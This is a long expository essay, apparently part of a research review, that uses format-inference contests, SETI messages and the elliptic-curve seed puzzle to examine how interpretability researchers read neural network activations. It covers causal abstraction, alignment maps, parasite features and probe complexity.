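The main sceptic, drawing on experience of reverse engineering, replied that the number of possible formats grows too fast to search them all. If each pixel of a picture takes up 64 bits, there are 1,953 ways to divide them among three colour channels, 39,711 among four, and 595,665 among five. A solver would have to try each of these with every plausible header length and picture width.

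The sceptic also argued that finding a file's structure does not reveal what its data mean. Suppose a file contains a megabyte of measurements from a machine, in records of 20 bytes. A compressor might detect that the first four bytes change slowly from one record to the next. Those bytes could still be a whole number, a fraction, or readings from two similar sensors side by side. Even if we knew they were a whole number from a temperature sensor, we would need the calibration table for that type of sensor to convert it to degrees.

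The number of possible formats is less of an obstacle than it looks. There are 2^63 ways to cut 64 bits into channels, too many to try one at a time, but that is only 63 bits of uncertainty. An ordinary colour picture of 1280 by 720 pixels contains 22 million bits. Many are redundant, so the picture is well past the unicity distance, the amount of data needed to single out one format. A solver can also search in stages, as people do with letter-substitution ciphers. The solver can work out the length of a pixel from the distance at which similar values recur, before knowing how the channels divide it. To find the picture's width, another participant suggested trying every possibility and keeping the one at which vertically adjacent pixels differ least.

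A picture and its mirror image do get the same score, as the sceptic objected, much as the four orientations of an Othello board do. The sceptic also argued that many wrong pictures must tie with the right one, because there are far more possible pictures than possible scores. But the solver compares only different layouts of one file, not all possible pictures, and few of those layouts are likely to look smooth by accident.

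This search relies on redundancy, which compression reduces, and most pictures on the internet are compressed. Both sides accepted that nobody could read a well-encrypted file this way. The argument about meaning also holds, since nobody can tell from smoothness whether a column of pressures is in kilopascals or pounds per square inch.

### Finding the width of the Arecibo message

In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a picture into space as a string of 1,679 binary digits. They chose that length because it is the product of two prime numbers, 23 and 73, so the digits can fill only two rectangles that have more than one row and more than one column. The digits form rough drawings of a person, a DNA molecule and the telescope when arranged in 73 rows of 23, but look close to random in 23 rows of 73.

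Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, recover the width without using the hint about primes. They arrange the digits at each width, dropping up to 1% of them if the last row is incomplete, and estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of the resulting picture. No program can compute this complexity in general, so they use three substitutes: the size of the file after ordinary compression, its Shannon entropy, and the Block Decomposition Method. The Block Decomposition Method cuts the picture into blocks of four by four digits and looks up each block in a table compiled by running trillions of small programs. It treats a block as simple if short programs often produce it, then combines the values of all the blocks.

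At the correct width, neighbouring parts of a drawing lie next to each other, and the blocks tend to contain simple patterns. At most other widths, each row is shifted sideways relative to the one above, which breaks up the patterns. The block measure therefore drops sharply at a width of 23.

A little noise hides the drop. Zenil and colleagues replaced some of the digits with random ones, which changes about half of those replaced. With 3% replaced, a small drop remained at width 23, but it disappeared when they replaced more. When they enlarged the picture sixfold in each direction, so that every digit became a square of 36 copies, the block measure still found the width with about 60% replaced. Such repetition helps mainly when the sender builds it in, because a receiver who copies a corrupted digit also copies the error.

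They also tried 102 photographs of about 300 by 200 pixels, each from a different category of object or scene. The block measure was lowest at the correct dimensions for 80% of them. Some failures were near misses, because multiples and fractions of the true width also preserve part of the pattern. In a three-dimensional scan of a knee, for example, a mirror-image arrangement scored best and the correct one came second.

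Zenil and colleagues call their method agnostic about how the sender encodes messages, but it depends on several assumptions. The sender must want to be understood and not be trying to mislead. The message must arrive uncompressed, because a fully compressed message looks random at every width. The receiver must also include the true layout among those it tries. Brian McConnell, a computer scientist, points out in Science News that a message could instead be a database whose entries are lists of lists, or a physics simulation with several measurements for each point in space and time.

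A companion paper, *Non-Random Data Encodes Its Geometric and Topological Dimensions* (Zenil, Abrahão and Ozelim, 2024), supports the method by proving that, under certain conditions, the least complex arrangement becomes overwhelmingly likely to be the right one as messages get longer. One condition is that the layout must be much simpler than the content. If an elaborate layout carries simple content, minimising total complexity can recover the content but get the layout wrong. Another is that the content's complexity must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the message's length. A very regular pattern can satisfy this, but photographs can't, because their shortest descriptions grow roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. The support for using the method on photographs therefore comes from the experiments.

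### Messages that people designed to be understood

Someone who recovers a file's layout may still have most of the work of interpreting it left to do. In *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, Heller (2017) reports that the astronomer Frank Drake sent an early version of the Arecibo message to nine colleagues in 1962. One of them, Bernard Oliver, replied with a string of digits that formed a picture of an olive in a Martini glass. Oliver had clearly realised that Drake's message was a picture, but Heller says that even an educated person could hardly have interpreted its content. About a year later, an electronics engineer who had seen the message in a magazine for amateur code-breakers decoded it.

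*Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes a more ambitious test without pictures. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) Busch wrote a message of about 75 kilobits in an invented language and repeated its parts about three times on average. Reddick tried to decipher a copy that was missing the first 10–20% and about 2% of the rest.

The message was written in eight-digit words using the digits 0 to 3. Reddick noticed that two words were far more common than any others, occurred almost equally often, and regularly appeared next to each other in one order but never the reverse. She concluded that they were closing and opening brackets. Within the brackets, one symbol often stood between two identical words, and another always stood between two different ones, so these meant "equals" and "does not equal". This gave her the notation for whole numbers,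 then arithmetic, and then constants such as π.

The hardest step was from mathematics to physics. The message introduced units through quantities that any physicist would recognise, such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. Once Reddick had the units, she found the rest easy to follow. The message described atoms, the Sun, the planets and a world with plenty of oxygen in its atmosphere. She finished in about twelve hours, mostly with pencil and paper. Busch and Reddick also gave the message to five undergraduates, who spent no more than an hour each on it, and three found the brackets.

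Reddick's early steps relied on patterns within the message, and her later ones on physics that she and Busch had both studied. For example, she recognised the formula for water and used it to work out the chemistry faster than Busch had planned. The test was also not entirely blind, because she knew in advance that the message wasn't a picture of the usual kind, and she already knew the composition of the Sun.

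Heller's own test had many more participants. In April 2016, Heller posted a string of 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook and presented it as a message from a planetary system 50 light years away. The length is the product of three primes, 7 × 359 × 757, and the digits form seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels. The first page is a frame showing the page size, the second counts from 0 to 756, and the third lists prime numbers. The other four are pictures, each with two numbers at the top that give a length and a time in units derived from physical constants.

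By the deadline in early June, Heller had received 66 correct solutions, about half of them from people who had worked without hints from others. Solvers had to answer six questions, for example about the aliens' height (2.45 metres) and lifespan (180 years). But they could tell from the questions that the message described bodies, a transmitter and a home world. Heller accepts that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth, because sender and receivers share much of their science and culture.

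A large group can also take a long time to decode a message. In May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a signal for "A Sign in Space", a project by the artist Daniela de Paulis. According to Slashdot's *'Alien' Signal Decoded*, which quotes the European Space Agency, a community of 5,000 people extracted the message from the raw radio data in ten days. Scientific American describes the message as an 8.2-kilobyte picture of five speckled clusters on a blank background. People suggested that it showed a star map, a set of molecules, Morse code or what the aliens looked like. After about a year, a father and daughter found a way to turn the clusters into a simple image of five amino acids. The image's intended meaning is still open to interpretation.

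### The LessWrong contests

The dispute on LessWrong prompted another user to set a contest in June 2022. The task was to explain a file of 16,760 bytes, ideally by writing a short program that generated it. Participants noticed that every eighth byte took one of only four values, which suggested units of eight bytes. One participant read these units as floating-point numbers, the standard way for computers to store fractions, and got a series that began with the tidy decimals 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5.

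Some numbers in the series are half of an earlier one (the fourth, 0.65, is half of the first), and others come in pairs that differ only in sign. A participant worked out the whole rule from clues like these. The program keeps a list of numbers and looks at the next two, x and y. If both lie between −2 and 2, it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end of the list and moves on two places. Otherwise it adds x/2 to the end and moves on one place. For example, −0.5 and 0.65 give 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

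A solver reproduced the file exactly after two of the fourteen days allowed. The solver's program was about twenty lines long, whereas ordinary compression had only shrunk the file to 59% of its size, or about 10,000 bytes. But the contest was a weak test of format inference, because the file used the floating-point format, which programmers already know. The setter later regretted using it, and the sceptic from the original dispute pointed out that the argument had never been about trivial encodings.

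The sceptic then built a file of 2.1 million bytes that was supposed to come from an alien sensor. It contained a picture in which each pixel recorded only one colour, as in a digital camera's sensor, and was stored as a 24-bit number with some random noise. The sceptic also added a header, and a check bit after every six bits. Solvers could soon make out an image, even with the wrong unit size and most of the data left out, and the sceptic conceded that the hard part was then over. One solver went on to find the check bits, the colour pattern and the exact formula for the noise, and identified the picture as a stock photograph of the metal bismuth.

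Knowing all this saved surprisingly little space. The best general-purpose compressor reduced the original file to 760,584 bytes, and the best method that used the layout needed 712,439 bytes without the headers, about 6% less. Noise took up 465,255 of those bytes. Another general-purpose compressor did worse after the solver had removed the check bits and put the values in a tidy order. A method that picks the layout with the smallest compressed size can therefore reject the correct layout if the compressor is poorly suited to it.

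The optimist had hoped for a decompressor that modelled the object in the picture, but nobody produced one. The solver explained that a three-dimensional model of the crystal, with calculations of how light fell on it, might save more space than it took up when compressing dozens or hundreds of photographs, but not when compressing one. So even the shortest description of a picture may not include a model of the object it shows.

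In the contest setter's next puzzle, *Challenge*, the format mattered less than the computation. The setter again wrote a short program, this time using only whole-number arithmetic, basic logic and lists, and said they would be "shocked if anyone solved this one". By May 2024, nobody had posted a solution in the thread. In the first contest, each number depended on one or two earlier ones, so participants could confirm part of the rule before they had the rest. The new program ran for nearly ten minutes, long enough for billions of elementary steps, and its output may have allowed far fewer of these partial checks. If solvers can recognise the right program only by running it, a strong preference for short programs doesn't help them much.

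### The elliptic-curve seeds

Cryptographers have faced a similar problem outside any contest. Widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures messages and signatures, depend on a few "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency supplied them without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness. An agency employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and searchers tried to find it. In October 2023, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced a bounty for finding the seeds' origin.

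A simple count shows why an exact match between the seeds and the output of a short program would be convincing. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so they can produce fewer than 2^(k+1) of the 2^n possible strings of n bits. The chance that a random string of n bits matches the output of any of them is therefore less than

2^(k + 1 − n)

Each seed is 160 bits long. Suppose someone tries about a million (2^20) familiar generators, each with every possible 32-bit clock value. That makes 2^52 candidates, and the chance that any of them matches one random seed by accident is about 2^(−108). Someone could design a generator to produce the seeds, but unless it exploited a real regularity in them, it would have to contain them in some form and would be correspondingly long. A match from a generator in ordinary use would therefore be good evidence of where the seeds came from.

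For the floating-point file, n is about 134,000 bits and k is a few thousand, so an accidental match is even less likely. Yet two different rules produce the same file. The setter's program combines two numbers if both are smaller than 2 in size, and the solver's program combines them if neither is larger than 2, so the programs would differ only on a value of exactly 2. An exact match rules out unrelated explanations, but it can't distinguish between similar rules that differ only on cases absent from the data.

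It also does not establish why somebody ran the program. If the seeds came from a generator initialized from the clock, a hidden weakness would be much less plausible, but only because people know how someone would plant one.

### What carries over to activations

Most of the successes depended on conventions that senders and solvers shared, such as rectangular pictures, prime numbers, floating-point formats and chemical formulas. Nobody designed a network's code to be read, and OthelloGPT could have stored the board in any form that its later layers could use. The success rates in these tests are therefore a poor guide to how often researchers will read a network correctly. A network is more like the sceptic's machine with an unknown calibration table than like the Arecibo message.

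Researchers already know the outer layout, which many of the solvers had to find. They still have to find which combinations of OthelloGPT's 512 numbers belong together, and the Arecibo method offers little help. Solvers using that method had fewer than 1,679 widths to try and could rely on neighbouring pixels being similar. The 512 numbers have no such order, and a feature could lie along any of a continuous range of directions. Researchers could still search for the least complex arrangement, but they would first have to decide which regularities count as simple.

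However, the solvers had only a fixed file, while researchers can run a network as often as they like. The sceptic stressed the importance of this difference. Engineers decode an unknown camera format by photographing a white wall, a red wall and a checkerboard and comparing the files. They decode a video game's saved files by entering a known name or date and seeing which bytes change. They also alter bytes, load the file and read the error messages. The sceptic doubted that more data alone would usually reveal what a file means, but thought such experiments could.

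Interpretability researchers can choose inputs that differ in a single respect, or edit an activation and see how the output changes, as Nanda and colleagues did when they flipped discs in OthelloGPT's representation of the board. The later layers correspond to the software that reads the file. In this respect, the blind tests understate how much researchers can learn from a network.

Experiments can still show that a value matters without showing what it means. The sceptic described formats in which engineers know that one particular byte must always be 203, because the software rejects anything else, but don't know what the number is for. Similarly, researchers could find a direction in a network's activations that reliably changes its output and still not know what it represents.

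An exact match, which settled the floating-point contest, is also a less useful test for neural networks. The network itself is already a program that reproduces every activation exactly. Researchers want a much shorter account in terms that people understand, and such accounts usually match the activations only approximately. When the match is approximate, the count of short programs supports a reading only to the extent that the reading predicts the data. Most of what remained unexplained in the bismuth file was noise that the sceptic had added on purpose. But a network computes all of its activations, including the parts that a reading fails to predict, and later layers may be using those parts.

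## What happens when any decoder is allowed

Anyone can make a reading fit if the decoder can do enough of the computation itself. Philosophers of mind argued about this problem decades before interpretability researchers encountered it in neural networks.

### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an idealised machine that steps through a limited set of states according to fixed rules. His argument requires only that we can label the object's states however we like. A traffic light goes from green to yellow to red and back to green. A rock's atoms keep moving, so the rock goes through a series of slightly different physical states. If we label the first and fourth of these states "green", the second "yellow" and the third "red", the rock has gone through the traffic light's sequence. Shagrir, a philosopher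 of computation, notes that John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. According to *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, if an object runs any computation that can be mapped onto it, then a piece of the Berlin Wall runs Microsoft Word, and saying that a laptop runs it too means very little.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementing a computation requires much more. The labels on the rock cover only the states it went through, whereas a traffic light would also respond correctly if someone pressed the pedestrian button. Chalmers also requires the object to have parts that match the components of the computation's state and affect one another in the same pattern. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that any object implements the sequence of states an automaton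 goes through in a single run. Even if this is true, an engineer can't learn from a single run what the object would do with a different input.

Other replies concern how people find the map. Petroncini, writing on LessWrong, points out that engineers can fix the map from a processor's voltages to bits before any program runs, whereas we can label the rock's states only after working out what the program does. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) suggests a way to measure the difference. To play chess with a waterfall, we would have to translate the board position into a state of the water, let the water fall, and translate its final state into a move. Computer scientists call such a translation a reduction, and it is only useful if it takes less work than solving the problem directly. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) restates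 Aaronson's conjecture that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, some other program plays equally well with similar resources and no waterfall.

In effect, Aaronson does not credit a system with work done by the map used to interpret it. The same rule excludes the decoder that reads OthelloGPT's board by replaying the list of moves, since that decoder would work just as well without the network.

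### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Causal abstraction applies Chalmers's requirement to neural networks. It treats an algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from others. The algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changes to the network's activations have the effects the algorithm predicts. A function called the alignment map matches activations to the algorithm's variables.

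Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables: B₁ records whether the first pair matches, and B₂ whether the second does. It answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal. In a small network built by hand, the objects are numbers x₁ to x₄, and two of the neurons compute

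H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both are zero if the first pair matches, and exactly one is positive if it does not, so together they correspond to B₁.

We can test this with an interchange intervention, which copies part of an activation from one run of the network into another. Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 1, 0). The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no". We run the network on a source input whose first pair is (1, 0) and copy H₁ and H₂ from that run into the base run. According to the algorithm, B₁ is now false, B₂ is still false, and the answer should change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

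Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and a different group of colleagues had earlier found no such neurons in a network trained on this task, but they did find the variables after rotating the activations of a layer. The swap then takes place in the rotated coordinates. Researchers apply a reversible alignment map φ to both activations, copy the coordinates assigned to the variable, and undo the map:

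h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the swaps produce the predicted outputs. Researchers have usually limited φ to rotations or other linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes trivial if φ can be any reversible function. Every algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, under these conditions:

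- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with sentences or digital images.
- The network is input-injective: two different inputs never produce the same activation in any layer.
- The network is output-surjective: in every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to match the algorithm's variables to neurons in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
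- The network gives the correct output for every input.

The proof constructs φ in two stages, first giving each activation its own serial number and then writing that number into every coordinate. This is possible because the inputs are countable, so the activations that occur in a layer are countable too, and there are enough real numbers to label them all. Anyone who reads a single coordinate can then look up which input produced it and work out the value of any variable in any algorithm.

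After a swap, some coordinates carry the source's serial number and the rest carry the base's. No input produces such a mixture, so we can choose freely which activation φ⁻¹ maps it to. We use the serial numbers to look up both inputs, calculate the output the algorithm predicts for this swap, and choose an unused activation that makes the network produce that output. Output-surjectivity guarantees enough such activations.

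The map therefore contains all the answers, as it did with the rock. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output. If OthelloGPT met these conditions, an algorithm that stores the board by colour and one that stores it by player would both score 100%, and so would one that stores no board and works from the list of moves.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost always satisfy input-injectivity before training. Both that proof and the trick with serial numbers assume infinitely precise numbers. A coordinate stored in 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, too few to number every sentence. So the theorem shows that the definition is too permissive, but not how permissive it is for maps of practical size.

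### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues first trained small networks on the task with two pairs of objects. They compared three kinds of map: one that selects individual neurons, a linear one, and a nonlinear one that is itself a reversible neural network with up to ten layers. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would usually suggest that the variables are easiest to find in earlier layers. With the nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in a network whose weights were still random.

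Their second task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names are repeated in the same order or in reverse. Sutter and colleagues tried to align it with Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest sizes learn the task, but the nonlinear map aligned the algorithm with models of every size. It reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights.

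The experiments went further than the theorem by including random models, which it doesn't cover because they don't solve the task. But they fell short of it for one of the algorithms for the first task, which copies the first object into a variable. No map did better than about 50% with that algorithm. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small, because the network's activations still identified the first object. The maps for the sentence task also failed on sentences with names that weren't in their training data, so they had probably memorised something about the names they were trained on.

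### Maps become simpler during training

The largest Pythia model in these experiments begins to solve the sentence task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map is nearly perfectly accurate throughout, even before training starts. Maps with one or two layers reach perfect accuracy only later in training. A linear map's accuracy rises roughly along with the model's own and gets close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

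An alignment map has to find the variable in the activations and turn a change in that variable into the right output. A random network helps with neither, so the map has to supply most of the algorithm, whereas a trained network supplies more of it itself. If we count a map's computation against it, as Aaronson proposed, the penalty shrinks as the network learns. This supports the idea that training produces codes that are simple for the network's own later layers to use, and it doesn't depend on what people find natural.

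The trend is weaker evidence about which algorithm the network uses. Any algorithm with the right outputs should become easier to align as the network learns to produce those outputs, and Sutter and colleagues tested only one algorithm on the sentence task. A better test would compare the simplest adequate maps for several rival algorithms on the same network. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards linear codes, but they can't justify this formally. They add that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the map may also have learned part of the task.

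The non-linear representation dilemma is the problem of choosing which maps to allow when looking for variables in a network. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in other ways, but if they allow any map, they will find every variable they look for. Between these extremes, they have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no accepted rule for weighing the two.

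### The earlier debate about probes

Interpretability researchers faced the same trade-off before they began swapping activations. In the 2010s, they commonly trained decoders called probes to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from a network's activations. A powerful probe could succeed by learning the task itself.

As a control, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising which label goes with which word, so they judged each probe by how much better it did on the real task than on the control. This measure favours simple probes, which are bad at memorising.

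Pimentel and colleagues (2020) objected that anyone measuring how much information the activations contain should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. But the activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does, and they contain just as much if no two sentences share an activation. That condition, the input-injectivity of the later theorem, makes the question trivial for any network that satisfies it, trained or not. In another paper from the same year, Pimentel and colleagues therefore suggested reporting the best accuracy at each level of complexity instead of choosing a single probe.

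Voita and Titov (2020) put accuracy and complexity into the same units by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, sender and receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use the predictions to compress the next batch. If the activations present the property in an accessible form, the probes soon become accurate and later batches cost little. A large probe may eventually memorise random labels too, but only after the sender has spent many bits on them. The total still depends on the family of probes and how they learn, just as description length depends on the description language. (Researchers have since applied description length to whole explanations of networks as well.)

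Sutter and colleagues consider this debate unresolved and see their results as a new version of it. With a powerful enough map, a swap can succeed whether or not the network uses the information, so it doesn't provide the test of use that many researchers had hoped would settle the debate.

### 45,543 readings of one small network

Limiting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* allows only very simple maps, which split a neuron's activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. One of its networks computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network contains 85 circuits, meaning parts that still compute XOR perfectly when the experimenters remove everything else. The circuits average 535.8 consistent readings each as sets of logic gates, for a total of 45,543. This total doesn't count readings that differ only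 by swapping 0 and 1.

The experimenters also worked in the other direction, choosing two different algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could hold their variables. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

Picking one reading out of 45,543 takes only about 15.5 bits of information, but all of them pass the test perfectly, so a prior would have to supply every bit. The paper questions whether a preference for sparse circuits could do this, and whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a different explanation. Under such a preference, an extra node counts against an explanation by only a few bits, which is too little to rule it out.

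The number of readings grows quickly with the size of the network. When the experimenters widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one placement, and none had only one circuit reading.

XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so a wrong reading has few chances to fail. Large networks have to do many things with the same neurons, which could rule out more readings. The experiments give some support for this, since networks trained on up to four logical functions at once had fewer readings of each. But realistic data alone didn't solve the problem. A network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

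### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. Its example is a rule that no English speaker follows, in which the verb is singular if the subject is a man and plural if the subject is a woman.

Suppose a language model stores grammatical number along one direction, where negative values lead to "is" and positive values lead to "are". Suppose it also has a neuron that is −1 for men and +1 for women but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's behaviour. An alignment map can still use a coordinate that runs diagonally between the gender and number directions. If singular subjects have a number value of −0.5, a sentence about a man sits at (−1, −0.5) and one about a woman at (1, −0.5). Copying the diagonal coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's moves it to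 (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, even though only the map links them.

They call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always connect the two directions if both exist and the two groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart along the separating direction. A similar theorem holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

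They then looked for parasite features in real models, using maps that rotate the activations and also apply a linear transformation to just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such maps made the gender of the subject change the number of the verb. Rotations alone had a less reliable effect.

The second case is more worrying because the variable is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. Earlier researchers, using rotations, could not find this carried digit in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. The slightly more flexible map appeared to reveal it. Copying the variable from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81.

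Further tests suggested that the model does not use this variable to add. The researchers moved the activations to points throughout the map's two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each point. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. For subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned, as one would expect if the model uses what it detects. Removing the two-dimensional space lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The researchers could also connect the carry to changes in the answer other than ten, which makes no arithmetical sense.

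The removal test is not decisive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also leave one part of their definition informal, since they offer signs that two directions are unrelated but no general test. Even so, a researcher who relied only on the swaps would have reported that the model carries the one.

Nanda and colleagues edited OthelloGPT's representation of the board along the same directions that their linear decoders had found. They didn't train a map to make the edits work, so it is less likely that a map connected a direction that separates board states with a different one that steers the model. A decoder could still happen to find a direction that steers something unrelated, but that is harder to believe when the same method works for discs all over the board.

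### The linear representation hypothesis

The choice of linear maps rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which Sutter and colleagues define as the claim that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. A subspace can have one dimension (a direction), two (a plane), or more. The hypothesis is weaker than the claim that each feature has its own neuron.

Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear methods to find variables in many kinds of task, including arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, and judgements of truth and grammar. Most of these studies assumed linearity, so they show that linear methods often succeed but not how often they miss something. The falling complexity of maps during training is better evidence because it comes from comparing linear and nonlinear maps on the same network. A plausible reason for networks to encode variables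 linearly is that the layers that receive an activation begin by taking weighted sums of it.

The weekday circle and the number spiral contradict the version of the hypothesis in which every feature is a single direction. They don't necessarily contradict the version that Olah and Jermyn, two interpretability researchers, argued for in 2024, in which linearity is about how features add and scale, not how many dimensions they have. A circle lies in a plane, and a map that swaps the whole plane can still be linear.

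The concentric shells in recurrent networks are a clearer exception. These small networks learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. Each symbol has a direction, and its position in the sequence determines the activation's magnitude along that direction. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie on the same line at different magnitudes. No linear subspace contains only the symbol in third position, for example, so a linear map can't swap that symbol without disturbing the others.

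For large language models, the evidence is less clear. In 2021, White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with a linear one with the same number of parameters. This shows how the information is arranged, but not that the model uses it in that form. Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a nonlinearly encoded variable that affected a pretrained large language model's behaviour. *Parasite Features* cites several newer studies as growing evidence of nonlinear encoding. The carried digit in Llama shows why such cases are hard to settle. When rotations fail, the variable could have a more complicated code, or the model could be adding without using such a variable. A more flexible map will tend to succeed in either case.

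### Reasons to restrict the map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted maps and see no need to change the definition of implementation because of it. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if an elaborate map gives someone perfect control over the network in terms of that algorithm. They restrict the map only when the aim is to explain the network.

They give an example of a circuit that implements the matching algorithm only in this thin sense. The algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches. The circuit stores D₁, which is the same as B₁, and D₂, which is the final answer, but never computes B₂ separately. Because the answer is "yes" exactly when both pairs match or neither does, we can recover B₂ by checking whether D₁ equals D₂. This map is reversible and short. But to change B₁ without changing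 the recovered B₂, we have to replace some of the circuit's rules and not just its values. Many people would deny that the circuit really uses the matching algorithm.

According to Geiger and colleagues, this intuition is about good explanation, and good explanations help predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child really solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. An algorithm that exists only through an elaborate map gives no reason to expect this, because nothing ensures that the map will fit new inputs. Nonlinear maps failed in this way on unfamiliar names. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether language models would answer correctly on new versions of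 a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

This is a better defence of linear maps than convenience because researchers can test it, by checking which class of map predicts best on held-out inputs and choosing that one. Geiger and colleagues expect the best class to differ between kinds of network or between tasks. This test still can't decide between readings that predict equally well, like those of the AND/OR gate.

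Geiger and colleagues also need a preference for simplicity to explain how a network can misrepresent something. Suppose a network solves the matching task except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents this pair, but another algorithm, with a variable that means "the same, or this particular pair", fits the network perfectly and involves no mistake. This is Fodor's puzzle about the dog and the horse in bad light, and choosing the algorithm that best fits the network can't solve it. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may generally be better at predicting new behaviour, or that a system's tendency to correct itself could show which response was an error.

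### Safeguards

Interchange intervention accuracy checks only the network's output, and it usually relies on the assumption that the parts of the network outside the explanation don't matter. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proposes the causal abstraction error, which can also check intermediate variables. This measure adds random disturbances to the parts that the explanation leaves out. If these change the result, the explanation is missing something that matters.

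One study compared more than thirty measures on simulated systems whose correct explanations are known, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a 1970s microprocessor. It also introduced six pairs of correct and incorrect explanations that are hard to tell apart by observation. Interchange intervention accuracy detected the incorrect explanation in two of the six pairs, while the study's new measure detected it in all six. Versions of the new measure that did not disturb the omitted parts missed two of the incorrect explanations.

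Thirty interventions were often enough, but rare errors take more to find. If an explanation is wrong for one input in a hundred, researchers would probably need a few hundred random interventions to have a good chance of noticing. The number needed depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network.

This kind of check could expose the simplest parasite features. In the example with the unconnected gender neuron, the diagonal coordinate carries only half the number signal, and the coordinate at right angles to it carries the rest. Disturbing that second coordinate would change the verb, although the supposed rule involves only gender. A more complicated map might have coordinates that pass this test too. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't by itself prevent people from building a map complex enough to pass.

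Researchers can set a stricter test by running the same search on a network with random weights, or for a variable that makes no sense, as Hewitt and Liang did when they trained probes on random labels. If the search also succeeds there, its success on the trained network is not evidence that the network uses the variable. The random Pythia models and the rule about gender and verbs are controls of this kind. Such controls can show that a class of maps is too flexible, but a class that passes may still be too rigid to find what the network uses.

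## Choosing explanations of networks by description length

Researchers can compare explanations of different sizes by penalizing each one for the number of bits it takes to state, instead of deciding in advance which codes to allow. Voita and Titov did this for probes, and others have since applied the same method to whole explanations of a network's activations or weights.

### Sending activations through a dictionary

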